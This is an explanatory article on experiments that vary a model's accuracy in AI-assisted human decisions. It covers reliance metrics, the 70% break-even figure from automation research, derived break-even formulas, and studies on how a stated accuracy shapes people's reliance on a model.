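# Experiments that vary a machine learning model's accuracy in AI-assisted human decisions

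## How the experiments work, and the 70% figure from automation research

In AI-assisted decision-making, a machine learning model (a program that has learned from past cases to predict new ones) gives a prediction about a case, and a person makes the final decision. Developers have brought such models into healthcare, finance, criminal justice and hiring. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* that safety, ethical and legal concerns often rule out full automation in these fields. The hope is that the person will catch some of the model's mistakes and that the model's predictions will help prevent some of the person's. How well this works depends partly on the model's accuracy, which researchers have varied in experiments since about 2019. They give people predictions from models of different accuracy, record how often people follow the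 predictions, and count how many final decisions are correct.

Most of the tasks have answers that are already known. In the studies Lai and colleagues surveyed, participants predict whether a defendant will be rearrested within two years, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a hotel review is deceptive, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wants to see their date again.

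### One case, step by step

The speed-dating task comes from *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019). The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each participant first read a profile of a real speed-dater and his or her date. The profile gave their age, gender and race, how the speed-dater divided 100 points among six qualities such as sincerity and ambition, and how the speed-dater rated the date out of ten on those qualities. The participant then predicted whether the speed-dater wanted a second meeting. After that, the screen showed the model's prediction, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The real speed-daters had recorded their decisions, so Yin and colleagues could check the first answer, the model's prediction and the final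 answer against them.

Each participant did this forty times, in two blocks of twenty. Participants never saw the correct answer to an individual case, but between the blocks they saw their own score and the model's score on the first twenty. Researchers call such information outcome feedback, whether it comes after each decision or after a block.

Psychologists call this two-step procedure the Judge-Advisor System, with the person as judge and the model as adviser. It is still widely used. For example, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) follows the same steps and adds a confidence rating before and after the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance on AI objectively. Twenty used the two-step procedure and four showed the prediction from the start (some did both).

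The one-step design, which *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls "AI-first", is closer to how a busy professional might use a model. But researchers can't observe what the person would have answered alone and have to infer it, as *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) notes. A separate group working without any model gives an average for comparison, but not the first answer that a person who saw the model's output would have given to each case.

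Whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's output also changes what they do. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who had to give their own diagnosis first agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised a diagnosis. Those who saw the AI's output from the start followed it more, but their accuracy improved only marginally even though the AI was more accurate than they were, because they also adopted its errors. The sample was small, and the earlier experiments that the paper summarises had mixed results: one found a slight gain from answering first, another no difference, and a third less reliance on wrong advice. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment with 130 participants and a generative AI assistant, the group that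 answered first outperformed both the group that had help from the start and the group that had no help.

Giving a first answer seems to make people somewhat reluctant to change it, so agreement rates from one-step and two-step experiments are not directly comparable. This reluctance protects people from a poor model but reduces what they gain from a good one. People who know that a prediction is coming may also put less effort into their first answer, which would then understate what they can do alone.

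### What the researchers count

Unaided accuracy is the share of cases a person gets right without seeing the model's prediction. Model accuracy is the share the model gets right on the cases in question. Assisted accuracy is the share of final decisions the person gets right after seeing the prediction. Ten invented speed-dating cases show how these and the other measures work. The model gives each case a score from 0 to 100 for "yes" and predicts "yes" when the score is above 50.

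| Case | Truth | First answer | Model's score for yes | Model's prediction | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 90 | yes | yes | both right |
| 2 | yes | yes | 80 | yes | yes | both right |
| 3 | no | no | 20 | no | no | both right |
| 4 | no | no | 10 | no | no | both right |
| 5 | yes | no | 70 | yes | yes | person switches, rightly |
| 6 | no | yes | 30 | no | no | person switches, rightly |
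| 7 | yes | no | 60 | yes | no | person rejects a right prediction |
| 8 | no | no | 65 | yes | yes | person switches, wrongly |
| 9 | yes | yes | 40 | no | yes | person rejects a wrong prediction |
| 10 | no | yes | 85 | yes | yes | both wrong |

The person's first answer is right in six of the ten cases, and the model's prediction and the person's final answer are each right in seven. Unaided accuracy is therefore 60%, and model accuracy and assisted accuracy are both 70%. The model's help raised the person's accuracy by ten percentage points, but not above the model's own. If the person had kept their first answer in case 8, assisted accuracy would have been 80%, higher than either achieved alone. Researchers call this complementarity, and it is less common than a gain over working unaided. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 participants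 who saw predictions without explanations scored higher than the AI.

Yin and colleagues defined two measures of how far people follow the model. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the model's prediction, here eight of ten. It can overstate reliance, because in five of those eight cases the person had given the same answer before seeing the prediction. The switch fraction covers only the cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's prediction (cases 5 to 9). It is the share of those cases in which the person changed to the model's answer, here three of five, or 60%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that for numerical estimates, such as a house price, researchers instead use the "weight of advice", which measures how far a person shifts toward the advice on a continuous scale.

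A high switch fraction may be good or bad, depending on whether the model is right. Over-reliance is the fraction of the model's wrong answers that the person ends up with. The model is wrong in cases 8, 9 and 10, and the person ends up with its answer in two of them, so over-reliance is two in three. Under-reliance is the fraction of the model's right answers that the person rejects. The model is right in seven cases and the person rejects its answer in one, so under-reliance is one in seven.

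*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a narrower definition, counting over-reliance only where the person started with the right answer and gave it up. This excludes case 10, where the person's first answer was already wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) turns the same idea into two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and a right prediction in which the person switches (two of three here). Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and a wrong prediction in which the person keeps their answer (one of two). Over-reliance in the same ten cases is 67% or 50% depending on the definition, so anyone comparing rates across papers has to check which one the researchers used.

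Overall accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. If a model predicts yes six times and is right four times, its precision is 67%. If there were five real yeses, its recall is 80%. The difference matters most when one answer is rare. In the radiology experiment, only about 7% of the findings were present, so a model that always answered "absent" would have been about 93% accurate.

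A confidence score is the model's estimate of how likely a single prediction is to be right. The fourth column gives the score for yes, so case 4, with a score of 10, is a "no" with 90% confidence. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such scores separate the two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Pairing each of the five true yeses with each of the five true nos gives 25 pairs. The yes has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUC is 0.76.

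The break-even accuracy is the model accuracy at which people are equally accurate with and without the model's help. Below it, the model lowers their accuracy. None of the numbers above gives this value, and testing one model compares assisted and unaided accuracy at only one level of model accuracy. To find the break-even accuracy, researchers need either several models of different accuracy and an unaided baseline, or a formula that predicts it from how often people switch their answers rightly and wrongly.

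### Three things that "varying accuracy" can mean

An experimenter can change the stated accuracy, the figure people are told about the model, while keeping its predictions the same. This figure usually comes from earlier data. In their first experiment, with 1,994 participants, Yin and colleagues told different groups that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of past cases, and gave one group no figure. The figures were true because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies on 500 other speed-daters. All four models made identical predictions on the forty cases in the experiment, so any difference between the groups must come from the stated accuracy. This design cleanly tests whether people respond to accuracy claims, but it cannot locate a break-even accuracy, because every participant works with equally good predictions.

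The experimenter can instead change the model's actual errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) assigned participants to one of five AI assistants, four of which were right 66% of the time and the fifth 55%. The assistants also differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This method changes the quality of the advice, so assisted accuracy can rise or fall with it. Participants may not notice the change, because without outcome feedback they have to guess the model's observed accuracy, which is its accuracy on the cases they work through, perhaps from how often it agrees with them.

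The third possibility is to vary both stated and observed accuracy. In a later experiment with 1,042 participants, Yin and colleagues combined a stated accuracy of 50% or 90% with an observed accuracy of 55%, 80% or 100% on the first twenty cases. In the second twenty, everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of them right, so any difference in how the groups behaved there had to come from what they had read and seen before. The terms need to be kept separate because a participant could have read 90%, seen 55% and then worked with a model that was right 80% of the time.

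### Where the 70% figure comes from

Psychologists who study alarms and warning systems had looked for a break-even point well before these experiments. They studied diagnostic automation, meaning devices that judge whether a condition is present, such as a failing engine or a weapon in a bag, and alert an operator. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, report pooling 35 data points from 20 studies. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the method in detail in *Separation Management*, a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, but count 16 studies.

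The analysis included only studies in which operators could see all the raw data, so the aid had no information they lacked. Each study had to include a condition with no aid and at least one with an imperfect aid. It also had to report enough to calculate the aid's reliability, which is the share of all its responses that were correct and is the same as model accuracy. Operators had to know, from training or instructions, that the aid could be wrong.

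Wickens and Dixon scored each comparison with the unaided baseline as 1 if the aid made performance significantly better, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons from studies with several reliability levels received 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line to predict this score from the aid's reliability. The predicted score rose with reliability and crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. This evidence suggests that an aid with reliability below about 70% is more likely to worsen performance than improve it.

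*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) reports an experiment of the kind behind the 70% figure, and its results show what "hurt" meant. In it, 32 students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately awkward gauge for failures, which were readings outside a safe range. Some had no help with the gauge. Others had a voice alarm that was either perfect or right on only 60% of trials, with errors that were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another. Students without an alarm took 0.82 seconds on average to react to a failure, compared with 0.42 for those with the perfect alarm, 0.88 for those whose alarm missed failures and 1.91 for those whose alarm gave false alarms. Taken together, the two groups with imperfect alarms also did worse than the unaided students at detecting failures and at holding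 the target.

Other tasks in this literature were similarly physical. Rein and colleagues' list, which shares nine studies with the earlier review, includes helicopter flight, drone operation, driving, baggage screening and searches of artificial displays. Many of these studies measured speed as well as accuracy, and in several the operator was doing something else at the same time. An alarm can help such a person by freeing attention, or do harm by interrupting. Neither effect has an obvious counterpart when someone reads a dating profile at leisure and answers yes or no.

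The figure is also less certain than its later use suggests. Only five of the 16 studies that Rein and colleagues counted found that automation significantly harmed performance, so the lower end of the line is based on few results. The scoring also treats a small significant effect the same as a large one. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cited the same review and another study for a threshold around 0.75, while Rein and colleagues put it at 0.65 in their own re-analysis.

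A more basic reason to doubt that one number could serve for every task is that a model's benefit also depends on how accurate the person is without it. The invented model in the table is right 70% of the time, exactly at the crossover, yet the person using it gains ten percentage points because they were right only 60% of the time on their own. Wickens and Colcombe tie the benefit of a highly reliable aid to its being more reliable than the human alone, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly notes that taking more AI advice can hurt when the human is more accurate than the AI. *Beyond Accuracy* apparently did not treat 70% as a floor, since it chose 66% as high enough to be useful on a task where unaided people often managed around 55%.

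The first question is whether a similar break-even appears when the aid is a machine learning prediction and the task is to judge a person or a text, and if so, whether it stays near 70% or changes with people's unaided accuracy. The second is whether explanations change it. Many of these experiments show, next to the prediction, the features of the case that weighed most in it, or a few sentences of reasoning. If explanations help people tell the model's wrong predictions from its right ones, people could benefit from a weaker model, and the break-even would fall. If explanations only make every prediction more convincing, people would follow more of a weak model's wrong predictions, and the break-even would rise.

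## How accurate a model must be before it can help: the theory

In a yes/no task, a model's prediction can change how many answers a person gets right only when the person and the model disagree, in which case exactly one of them is right. Switching to the model's answer corrects a mistake if the model is right and introduces one if the person is right. Whether the model helps overall depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs and how often people switch in each.

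### Deriving the break-even accuracy

Let h be the person's unaided accuracy and a the model's accuracy. When the model is right and the person's first answer is wrong, the person switches in some share of cases, r+. When the model is wrong and the first answer is right, the person switches in some share r−. These are the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. If people always keep their answer when the model agrees with it, then:

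assisted accuracy = h + r+ × P(model right, person wrong) − r− × P(model wrong, person right)

Here P means the share of all cases. In the ten invented speed-dating cases, unaided accuracy was 60%, and the person switched to the right answer in two cases and away from it in one. The formula gives 60% + 20% − 10% = 70%, which matches the count of correct final answers.

The assumption about agreement seems safe, since few people would abandon an answer that the model has confirmed, and *Beyond AI advice* relies on it too. The restriction to two answers matters more, because in a multiple-choice task the person and the model can disagree and both be wrong. The formula would then need extra terms.

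Now suppose people can't tell right advice from wrong advice and accept both at the same rate, r. The model's accuracy is the share of cases both get right plus the share only the model gets right. The person's accuracy is the share both get right plus the share only the person gets right. Subtracting one from the other removes the cases both get right, so a − h is exactly the difference between the two kinds of disagreement. The formula becomes:

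assisted accuracy = h + r(a − h)

If people accept right and wrong advice at the same rate, the break-even accuracy for the model is the person's own accuracy. This holds however their errors are correlated, because the derivation doesn't use the correlation. Complementarity, where the person with advice is more accurate than either the person or the model alone, is then impossible, because the combined accuracy always lies between the two. It requires people to accept right advice more often than wrong advice.

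If the two rates differ, the break-even is the point where the gains and losses cancel. This does depend on the correlation. The simplest case is independent errors, where the model is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the person gets wrong. The share of cases only the model gets right is then a(1 − h), and the share only the person gets right is h(1 − a). Setting r+ × a(1 − h) equal to r− × h(1 − a) and rearranging gives:

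a/(1 − a) = [h/(1 − h)] × (r−/r+)

The left side is the odds that the model is right. At break-even, these equal the odds that the person is right, multiplied by the ratio of the acceptance rates (wrong advice to right advice). Someone who is right 63% of the time has odds of 63 to 37, or about 1.70. If they accept wrong advice half as often as right advice, the model needs odds of 0.85, or an accuracy of 46%. If they accept both equally often, it needs 63%. If they accept wrong advice one and a half times as often as right advice, perhaps because the model's mistakes look plausible, it needs odds of 2.55, or 72%.

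| Unaided accuracy | Break-even if r−/r+ = 0.5 | Break-even if r−/r+ = 1 | Break-even if r−/r+ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 38% | 55% | 65% |
| 63% | 46% | 63% | 72% |
| 70% | 54% | 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 67% | 80% | 86% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 93% |

A break-even below 50% means that any model better than a coin flip would help. The break-even depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If a warning about the model's accuracy makes people half as likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong, the break-even stays the same, but the possible gain and the possible harm both halve.

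In practice, the person's and the model's errors are probably correlated, because some cases are hard for both. Correlation moves the break-even accuracy toward the person's own accuracy. Suppose the share of cases that both get right is five percentage points higher than independence implies. For the person who is right 63% of the time, the break-even then rises from 46% to 50% at a ratio of 0.5 and falls from 72% to 70% at a ratio of 1.5.

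### Why a figure near 70% can appear without being a constant

Different combinations of a person's accuracy and how they respond to advice can give the same break-even of 70%. If the person's errors are independent of the model's, the break-even is 70% for someone who is right 63% of the time and accepts wrong advice about 1.4 times as often as right advice. It is also 70% for someone who is right 70% of the time and accepts both equally often, and for someone who is right 80% of the time and accepts wrong advice a little under 0.6 times as often as right advice.

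Researchers tend to choose tasks that people find difficult but not impossible. If unaided accuracy is between 60% and 80% in most of a set of studies, a line fitted through all of them could easily cross zero benefit near 70%, the figure Wickens and Dixon reported, even if the break-even accuracy for individual tasks ranged from 50% to 85%. This is only a possible explanation for the figure, and the formula omits effects on speed and multitasking, which their studies also counted.

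*Beyond AI advice* gives some idea of how often people accept AI advice in practice. It pools ten datasets on skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, reviews and rearrest. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and in 20% where it was wrong. The second rate is about 0.59 times the first, so people had some ability to tell good advice from bad. At these rates, and if the person's errors are independent of the model's, someone who is right 63% of the time would break even with a model that is right 50% of the time, while someone who is right 80% of the time would need one that is right 70% of the time.

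These rates are rough. In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so the researchers had to infer acceptance by comparing the two groups. The average may also hide large differences between tasks.

The ratio can also change with trust. *Beyond AI advice* treats accepting advice as a signal-detection problem, which separates people's ability to tell right advice from wrong from their general tendency to accept advice. The pooled rates imply that this ability is weak. If people became more trusting with no change in ability, and accepted 80% of right advice, they would also accept about 66% of wrong advice. The ratio of the two acceptance rates would rise from 0.59 to about 0.83, and the break-even accuracy for the person who is right 63% of the time would rise from 50% to about 58%. Encouraging people to follow a model more can therefore raise the accuracy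 it needs before it helps, even though it also increases the gain from a good model.

### When the model repeats what the person already knows

The formula takes the acceptance rates as given. Two 2026 papers by the same group of researchers look at where bad advice comes from to try to explain why people might accept it.

Suppose a doctor weighs a worrying test result against a reassuring physical examination and decides that the patient is healthy. A model given only the test result predicts disease. If the doctor treats this prediction as a second opinion, they count the test result twice, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. The test result may then outweigh the examination, and the doctor, having learned nothing new, would change a decision that had taken all the evidence into account.

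*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who estimate a number, such as a price, with an AI's help. The person and the AI each see some clues from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Someone who corrects perfectly for the overlap never does worse with the AI, because they can ignore whatever is redundant. For someone who neglects the overlap, even a weak AI helps if the overlap is below one half, but a weak AI makes their estimates worse if it is above one half. Above that point, the AI must be more accurate to help as the overlap grows.

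Combining a person's judgment with a model's can help a lot when their evidence overlaps little. In one example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from only one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease. If their evidence is independent, flags from both mean an 83% chance, which could justify treatment when a single flag might not.

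The yes/no version is closer to the experiments in this field. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) represent the person's evidence and the AI's evidence each as a number, positive for "yes", negative for "no", and larger in size when the evidence is stronger. Someone who neglects overlap multiplies the AI's number by a trust factor, adds the result to their own number, and answers according to the sign of the total. A trust factor of 1 means taking the AI's evidence at face value, and a lower one means discounting it. Harm is possible only if the overlap is greater than 1 minus half the trust factor, which is again one half at full trust.

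In this model, with full trust and an overlap of 90%, the person who is right 63% of the time breaks even when the AI is right about 62% of the time. An AI that is right 50% of the time leaves the person at 63%, because its evidence has no strength and so doesn't change the total. An AI that is right 57% of the time lowers assisted accuracy to about 62.5%. In this range, a more accurate AI makes the person less accurate, because it gives them more evidence to count twice and too little that is new. As the AI improves further, the benefit of the new evidence grows faster than the harm from double counting, and assisted accuracy rises again.

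This can happen in theory, but the predicted harm is small, at half a percentage point in this example. Even with complete overlap it would be only about 0.7 points, which most experiments couldn't detect. The predicted break-even accuracy is never above the person's own accuracy, at any level of trust or overlap. Double-counting of this kind therefore can't explain why someone who is right 63% of the time would need a model that is right 70% of the time.

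The harm is so mild partly because Kong and colleagues assume the AI conveys the true strength of its evidence, so a weak AI rarely overturns a confident person's judgment. Participants who see only the word "yes" may give a weak prediction as much weight as a strong one, and the harm could then be larger than this model implies.

An AI can more easily harm numerical estimates than yes/no answers. If it repeats a person's own evidence and the person counts that evidence twice, a yes/no answer stays the same, because doubling a number doesn't change its sign. But a numerical estimate moves too far from what the person would have guessed without any evidence, because they become too sure of the evidence they have. In the version by Amin and colleagues, an AI can therefore make estimates worse even when it is more accurate than the person, if the overlap between their evidence is high enough.

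Both papers also find an upper limit on the AI's accuracy, above which someone who double-counts does worse with the AI than the AI does alone. For the person with 63% accuracy, full trust and an overlap of one half, this limit is about 66%. In the yes/no version, lower trust reduces the harm from a weak, redundant AI but also lowers the limit, so no single level of trust is best for every model.

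### What the ChatBench data can and can't test

Kong and colleagues fitted their model to ChatBench, a public dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing an AI's response. Each worker had either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers and includes only cases where the AI's response gave a definite option.

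Workers' accuracy rose from 61% unaided to 82% with the AI. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85%, below the 88% that GPT-4o achieved alone. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, which was not significantly different from the 78.7% that Llama achieved alone. The estimated trust factor was 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322), meaning that workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it deserved.

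This does not test whether a weak AI can do harm. Both AIs were far more accurate than the workers, and in the model an AI can do harm only if it is less accurate than the workers. At a trust factor of 0.285, harm would also require an overlap above about 86%. The direct estimates of overlap were 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, while an indirect method gave 48% and 37%. Which AI overlapped more with the workers depends on the method, but every estimate is far below 86%.

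It is also unclear how far the workers neglected overlap. The parameter for this runs from 0 for complete neglect to 1 for full awareness, and the two methods gave 0.315 and 1. The researchers conclude that complete neglect doesn't fit the data but that the parameter is otherwise poorly determined. The direct estimate of overlap varied by subject, from about 20% in maths to almost zero in moral reasoning. The theory allows for such variation, but its simplest version doesn't predict the difference between the two AIs.

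The trust estimate has its own problems. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by the share of up to 50 attempts in which the AI got the same question right. The workers saw a single response, not this share, so some of their apparent distrust may just reflect that they couldn't know how reliable the AI was on that question. In about 62% of cases, the AI had been right in every attempt or wrong in every attempt, which counts as infinitely strong evidence in the model unless the researchers impose a limit. The trust estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on the limit. The model is also for yes/no decisions, while these questions had four options.

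A simulation shows why the low trust factor doesn't mean workers should trust the AI more. The researchers replaced the workers' final choices with a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than they were. With Llama, it was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. Unlike the rule, the workers could read the AI's reasoning, which apparently helped more with the weaker AI.

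Workers responded to the two AIs in much the same way, which is the most useful result for the break-even formula. After accounting for whether the worker and the AI were each right, the researchers found no detectable difference between the groups (p = 0.92). Almost all of the difference in benefit came from how often each AI was right when the worker was wrong, and how often it was wrong when the worker was right. This gives some support for holding acceptance rates fixed while varying a model's accuracy, at least when people have one model and it is clearly better than they are. It provides little evidence about models near the break-even point. These workers followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, far above the pooled rates in *Beyond AI advice*, so acceptance rates from one kind of task probably don't carry over to another.

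### Showing advice or combining separate judgments

If people can't tell good AI advice from bad, one option is not to show it to them. *Beyond AI advice* compares the usual procedure of showing people the advice with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides.

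The same formula covers this procedure. With independent errors and equally accurate people, the second person sides with a right AI with probability h and with a wrong AI with probability 1 − h. Putting these in place of r+ and r− gives:

accuracy of the tree = h + h(1 − h)(2a − 1)

The AI's break-even accuracy is 50%, whatever the people's own accuracy. Any AI that is better than chance helps, unless the people are always right or always wrong. The next table compares this method with showing people the AI's advice, using the pooled acceptance rates of 34% and 20%. All the figures assume independent errors.

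| Unaided accuracy | Model accuracy | Person shown advice | Tree with a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 70% | 68% | 72% |
| 80% | 60% | 78% | 83% |
| 88% | 84% | 89% | 95% |
| 51% | 87% | 64% | 69% |

In the second row, the AI's accuracy is below the break-even point for advice, so its advice does harm, but the tree still gains from the AI. The third row uses the accuracies of people and AI in a dataset of book reviews. The tree is hard to match at these accuracies, because people shown advice would have to accept about 85% of right advice and only 10% of wrong advice.

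The last row uses accuracies from a dataset of deceptive hotel reviews. Here the tree beats the typical user of advice but is still a poor choice. Its second person's accuracy is close to chance, so the tree would reach only 76% even with a perfect AI, while someone who followed all of the actual AI's predictions would reach 87%. Advice is therefore better than the tree when the AI is much more accurate than the people and they are willing to follow it. When the people are more accurate than the AI, advice can compete with the tree only if they reject most of it and can identify the few cases where it is right.

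The real data broadly fit this picture. The ten datasets contain about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people. In every one, the tree was more accurate than advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and the pooled difference was 4.45 points. Four datasets also had conditions in which the AI explained its prediction. In these conditions, the tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three, all from the hotel reviews.

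Errors were clearly not independent, though. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. Some of the same cases were evidently difficult for both people and the AI. People shown advice rejected far more of the wrong answers (80%), but this was partly because they rejected most advice of any kind.

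The tree's advantage therefore depends on the AI being right most of the time, as it was in 77% of cases. Compared with unaided people, the tree was about 16 points more accurate when the AI was right and 17 points less accurate when it was wrong. Advice raised accuracy by roughly 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about the same amount when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, both procedures would match unaided people when the AI was right about half the time, and the tree would become more accurate than advice at about 53%. These results suggest that the tree mainly increases the gain from a good AI and makes little difference to how accurate the AI must be to help. The 50% and 53% thresholds are extrapolations, since the AI was right at least 67% of the time in nine of the ten datasets.

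The comparison also favours the tree because the tree uses more human work. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, but the researchers compared it with a single person who had advice. They also constructed the tree's results by pairing answers that people had already given separately. The results depend heavily on who the second person is. In the datasets where the same people worked with and without the AI, a weak performer did 17 points better in a tree with a strong second person than with advice. With a weak second person, people at every level did one to three points worse in the tree than with advice.

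## Experiments that tell people how accurate the model is

A model's stated accuracy is often all a new user knows about its quality, and it may affect how readily people accept the model's predictions. Experiments that vary only the stated accuracy keep the model's actual accuracy (a) fixed, so the only terms in the break-even formula that can change are the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice.

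### Claims of 60% to 95% for the same predictions

In the first speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, the model's stated accuracy ranged from 60% to 95% across groups, and one group was given no figure. The other participants saw the figure again with every prediction. Some participants earned a flat $1.50, while others also earned $0.10 for each correct final answer. Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always shown as 80%.

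Before this feedback, people followed the model more if they had read a high accuracy figure. The effect was clear but small compared with the differences between individuals. Yin and colleagues measured it with eta squared, the share of the variation between participants that the stated accuracy accounts for. After the feedback, the effect was still statistically significant but only a sixth to a quarter as large.

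| Measure | Variation due to stated accuracy, before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

Self-reported trust is probably the least reliable of the three measures, because participants rated their trust for both halves at the end, when they already knew the model's score.

Before the feedback, people who had read that the model was 60% or 70% accurate followed it about as often as people who had read no figure. Almost all the significant differences were between these people and those who had read 90% or 95%. A claim therefore seems to start making a model more persuasive somewhere between 70% and 90%, but Yin and colleagues tested no figure in that range. This threshold for persuading people is different from the 70% break-even in automation research, which concerns whether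 following a model helps them. After the feedback, no two groups differed significantly in agreement fraction, and only five pairs did in switch fraction. Four of those five compared 60% with 90% or 95%.

The bonus for correct answers made no detectable difference. But it could add at most $4 to a participant's pay, so this result is weak evidence about decisions with serious consequences.

*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) reports that when people in this experiment saw no accuracy figure, they agreed with the model in about 75% of their final answers and switched in about 30% of disagreements. When they saw a figure of 90% or 95%, agreement was about 80%. If people always keep an answer that the model confirms, these averages imply that their first answers matched the prediction in about 64% of cases, and that seeing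 the figure raised switching from about 30% to about 44% of disagreements. The switch fraction therefore rose by about 14 points while agreement rose by about five, which may be why the effect is clearer in the switch fraction.

Yin and colleagues don't report whether the extra switching made people's final answers more accurate. In theory, the effect depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time alone and is equally likely to accept right and wrong advice. If the model is right 80% of the time, raising the acceptance rate from 30% to 44% lifts their assisted accuracy from 66% to about 69%. If the model is right 55% of the time, the same change lowers it from 58.5% to about 57.8%. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so researchers can't find the break-even accuracy, above which the model improves people's answers, by measuring only how willing people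 are to follow it.

### When the model's results contradict the claim

Yin and colleagues' second experiment, with 757 new participants, tested whether a stated accuracy still influences people when the model performs very poorly or perfectly. Some participants worked on cases where the model was right 55% of the time, and others on cases where it was always right. In each group, some read that the model's accuracy was 60% and others that it was 90%.

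Before the feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% accurate followed it more in both sets. The stated accuracy still had an effect after people saw a perfect score, but it had no detectable effect after they saw a score of 55% (p = 0.51 for agreement and 0.52 for switching).

People who dismissed the 90% claim after the model scored 55% had good reason. If the twenty cases are a fair sample, a model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 tries. People who had read 60% and then saw a perfect score were still influenced by the 60% claim, though they had almost as good a reason to dismiss it. A model that is right 60% of the time would get all twenty right only about once in 27,000 tries. People seem to have taken the strongest contrary evidence more seriously when it suggested the model was worse than claimed than when it suggested the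 model was better. However, a less accurate model could also get a perfect score if the cases were unusually easy.

Yin and colleagues couldn't compare the 55% and 100% groups directly because they had judged different speed-daters. The third experiment solved this by giving everyone the same cases, with identical predictions in the second half. People who had seen the model score better in the first half followed it more in the second, whether they had been told its accuracy was 50% or 90%. The effect was much clearer in the switch fraction than in the agreement fraction.

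The claimed accuracy also mattered in the third experiment, even among people who had seen the model score 55%. This seems to contradict the second experiment. Yin and colleagues suspect the results differ because the third experiment compared claims of 50% and 90%, while the second compared 60% and 90%. With these sample sizes, the wider gap may produce a detectable effect where the narrower one doesn't. A claim probably still has a small influence after people see the model perform poorly.

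### People compare the model with themselves

In all ten groups of the first experiment, people agreed with the model more after the feedback than before. This included people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and then learned that it had scored only 80%. If they had been comparing the score with the claimed accuracy, they should have trusted the model less.

Yin and colleagues considered two other explanations. People might compare their own score with the model's stated accuracy, or with the score they had just seen it achieve. To separate these, the researchers looked at people who scored above the stated accuracy but below the model's 80%. Someone who had read 60% and scored 70% would trust the model less if they compared their score with the stated accuracy, but more if they compared it with the model's actual score. These people switched more after the feedback. Among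 those who had read 60%, the switch fraction rose by 15 percentage points without a bonus and by 11 with one. The increases were larger among those who had read 70%, but they were not significant, and only 30 people in that group met the condition.

This suggests that people compare the model's performance with their own. The model outscored all but 68 of the 1,994 participants, and the group sizes imply that more than half scored 60% or less. Learning how low their own scores were may have changed participants' behaviour more than anything they learned about the model. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to try the task themselves before they start using a model.

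The analysis has two weaknesses. Yin and colleagues planned it after the main experiments, as an exploration of their data. Every participant also received the feedback, so some of the increase could be due to practice or tiredness. The exception to the pattern was a group in the second experiment who had read that the model was 90% accurate, then saw it score 55% and scored even lower themselves. They did not follow the model significantly more afterwards. A large gap between a model's stated and observed accuracy may make people reluctant to follow it even when it is more accurate than they are.

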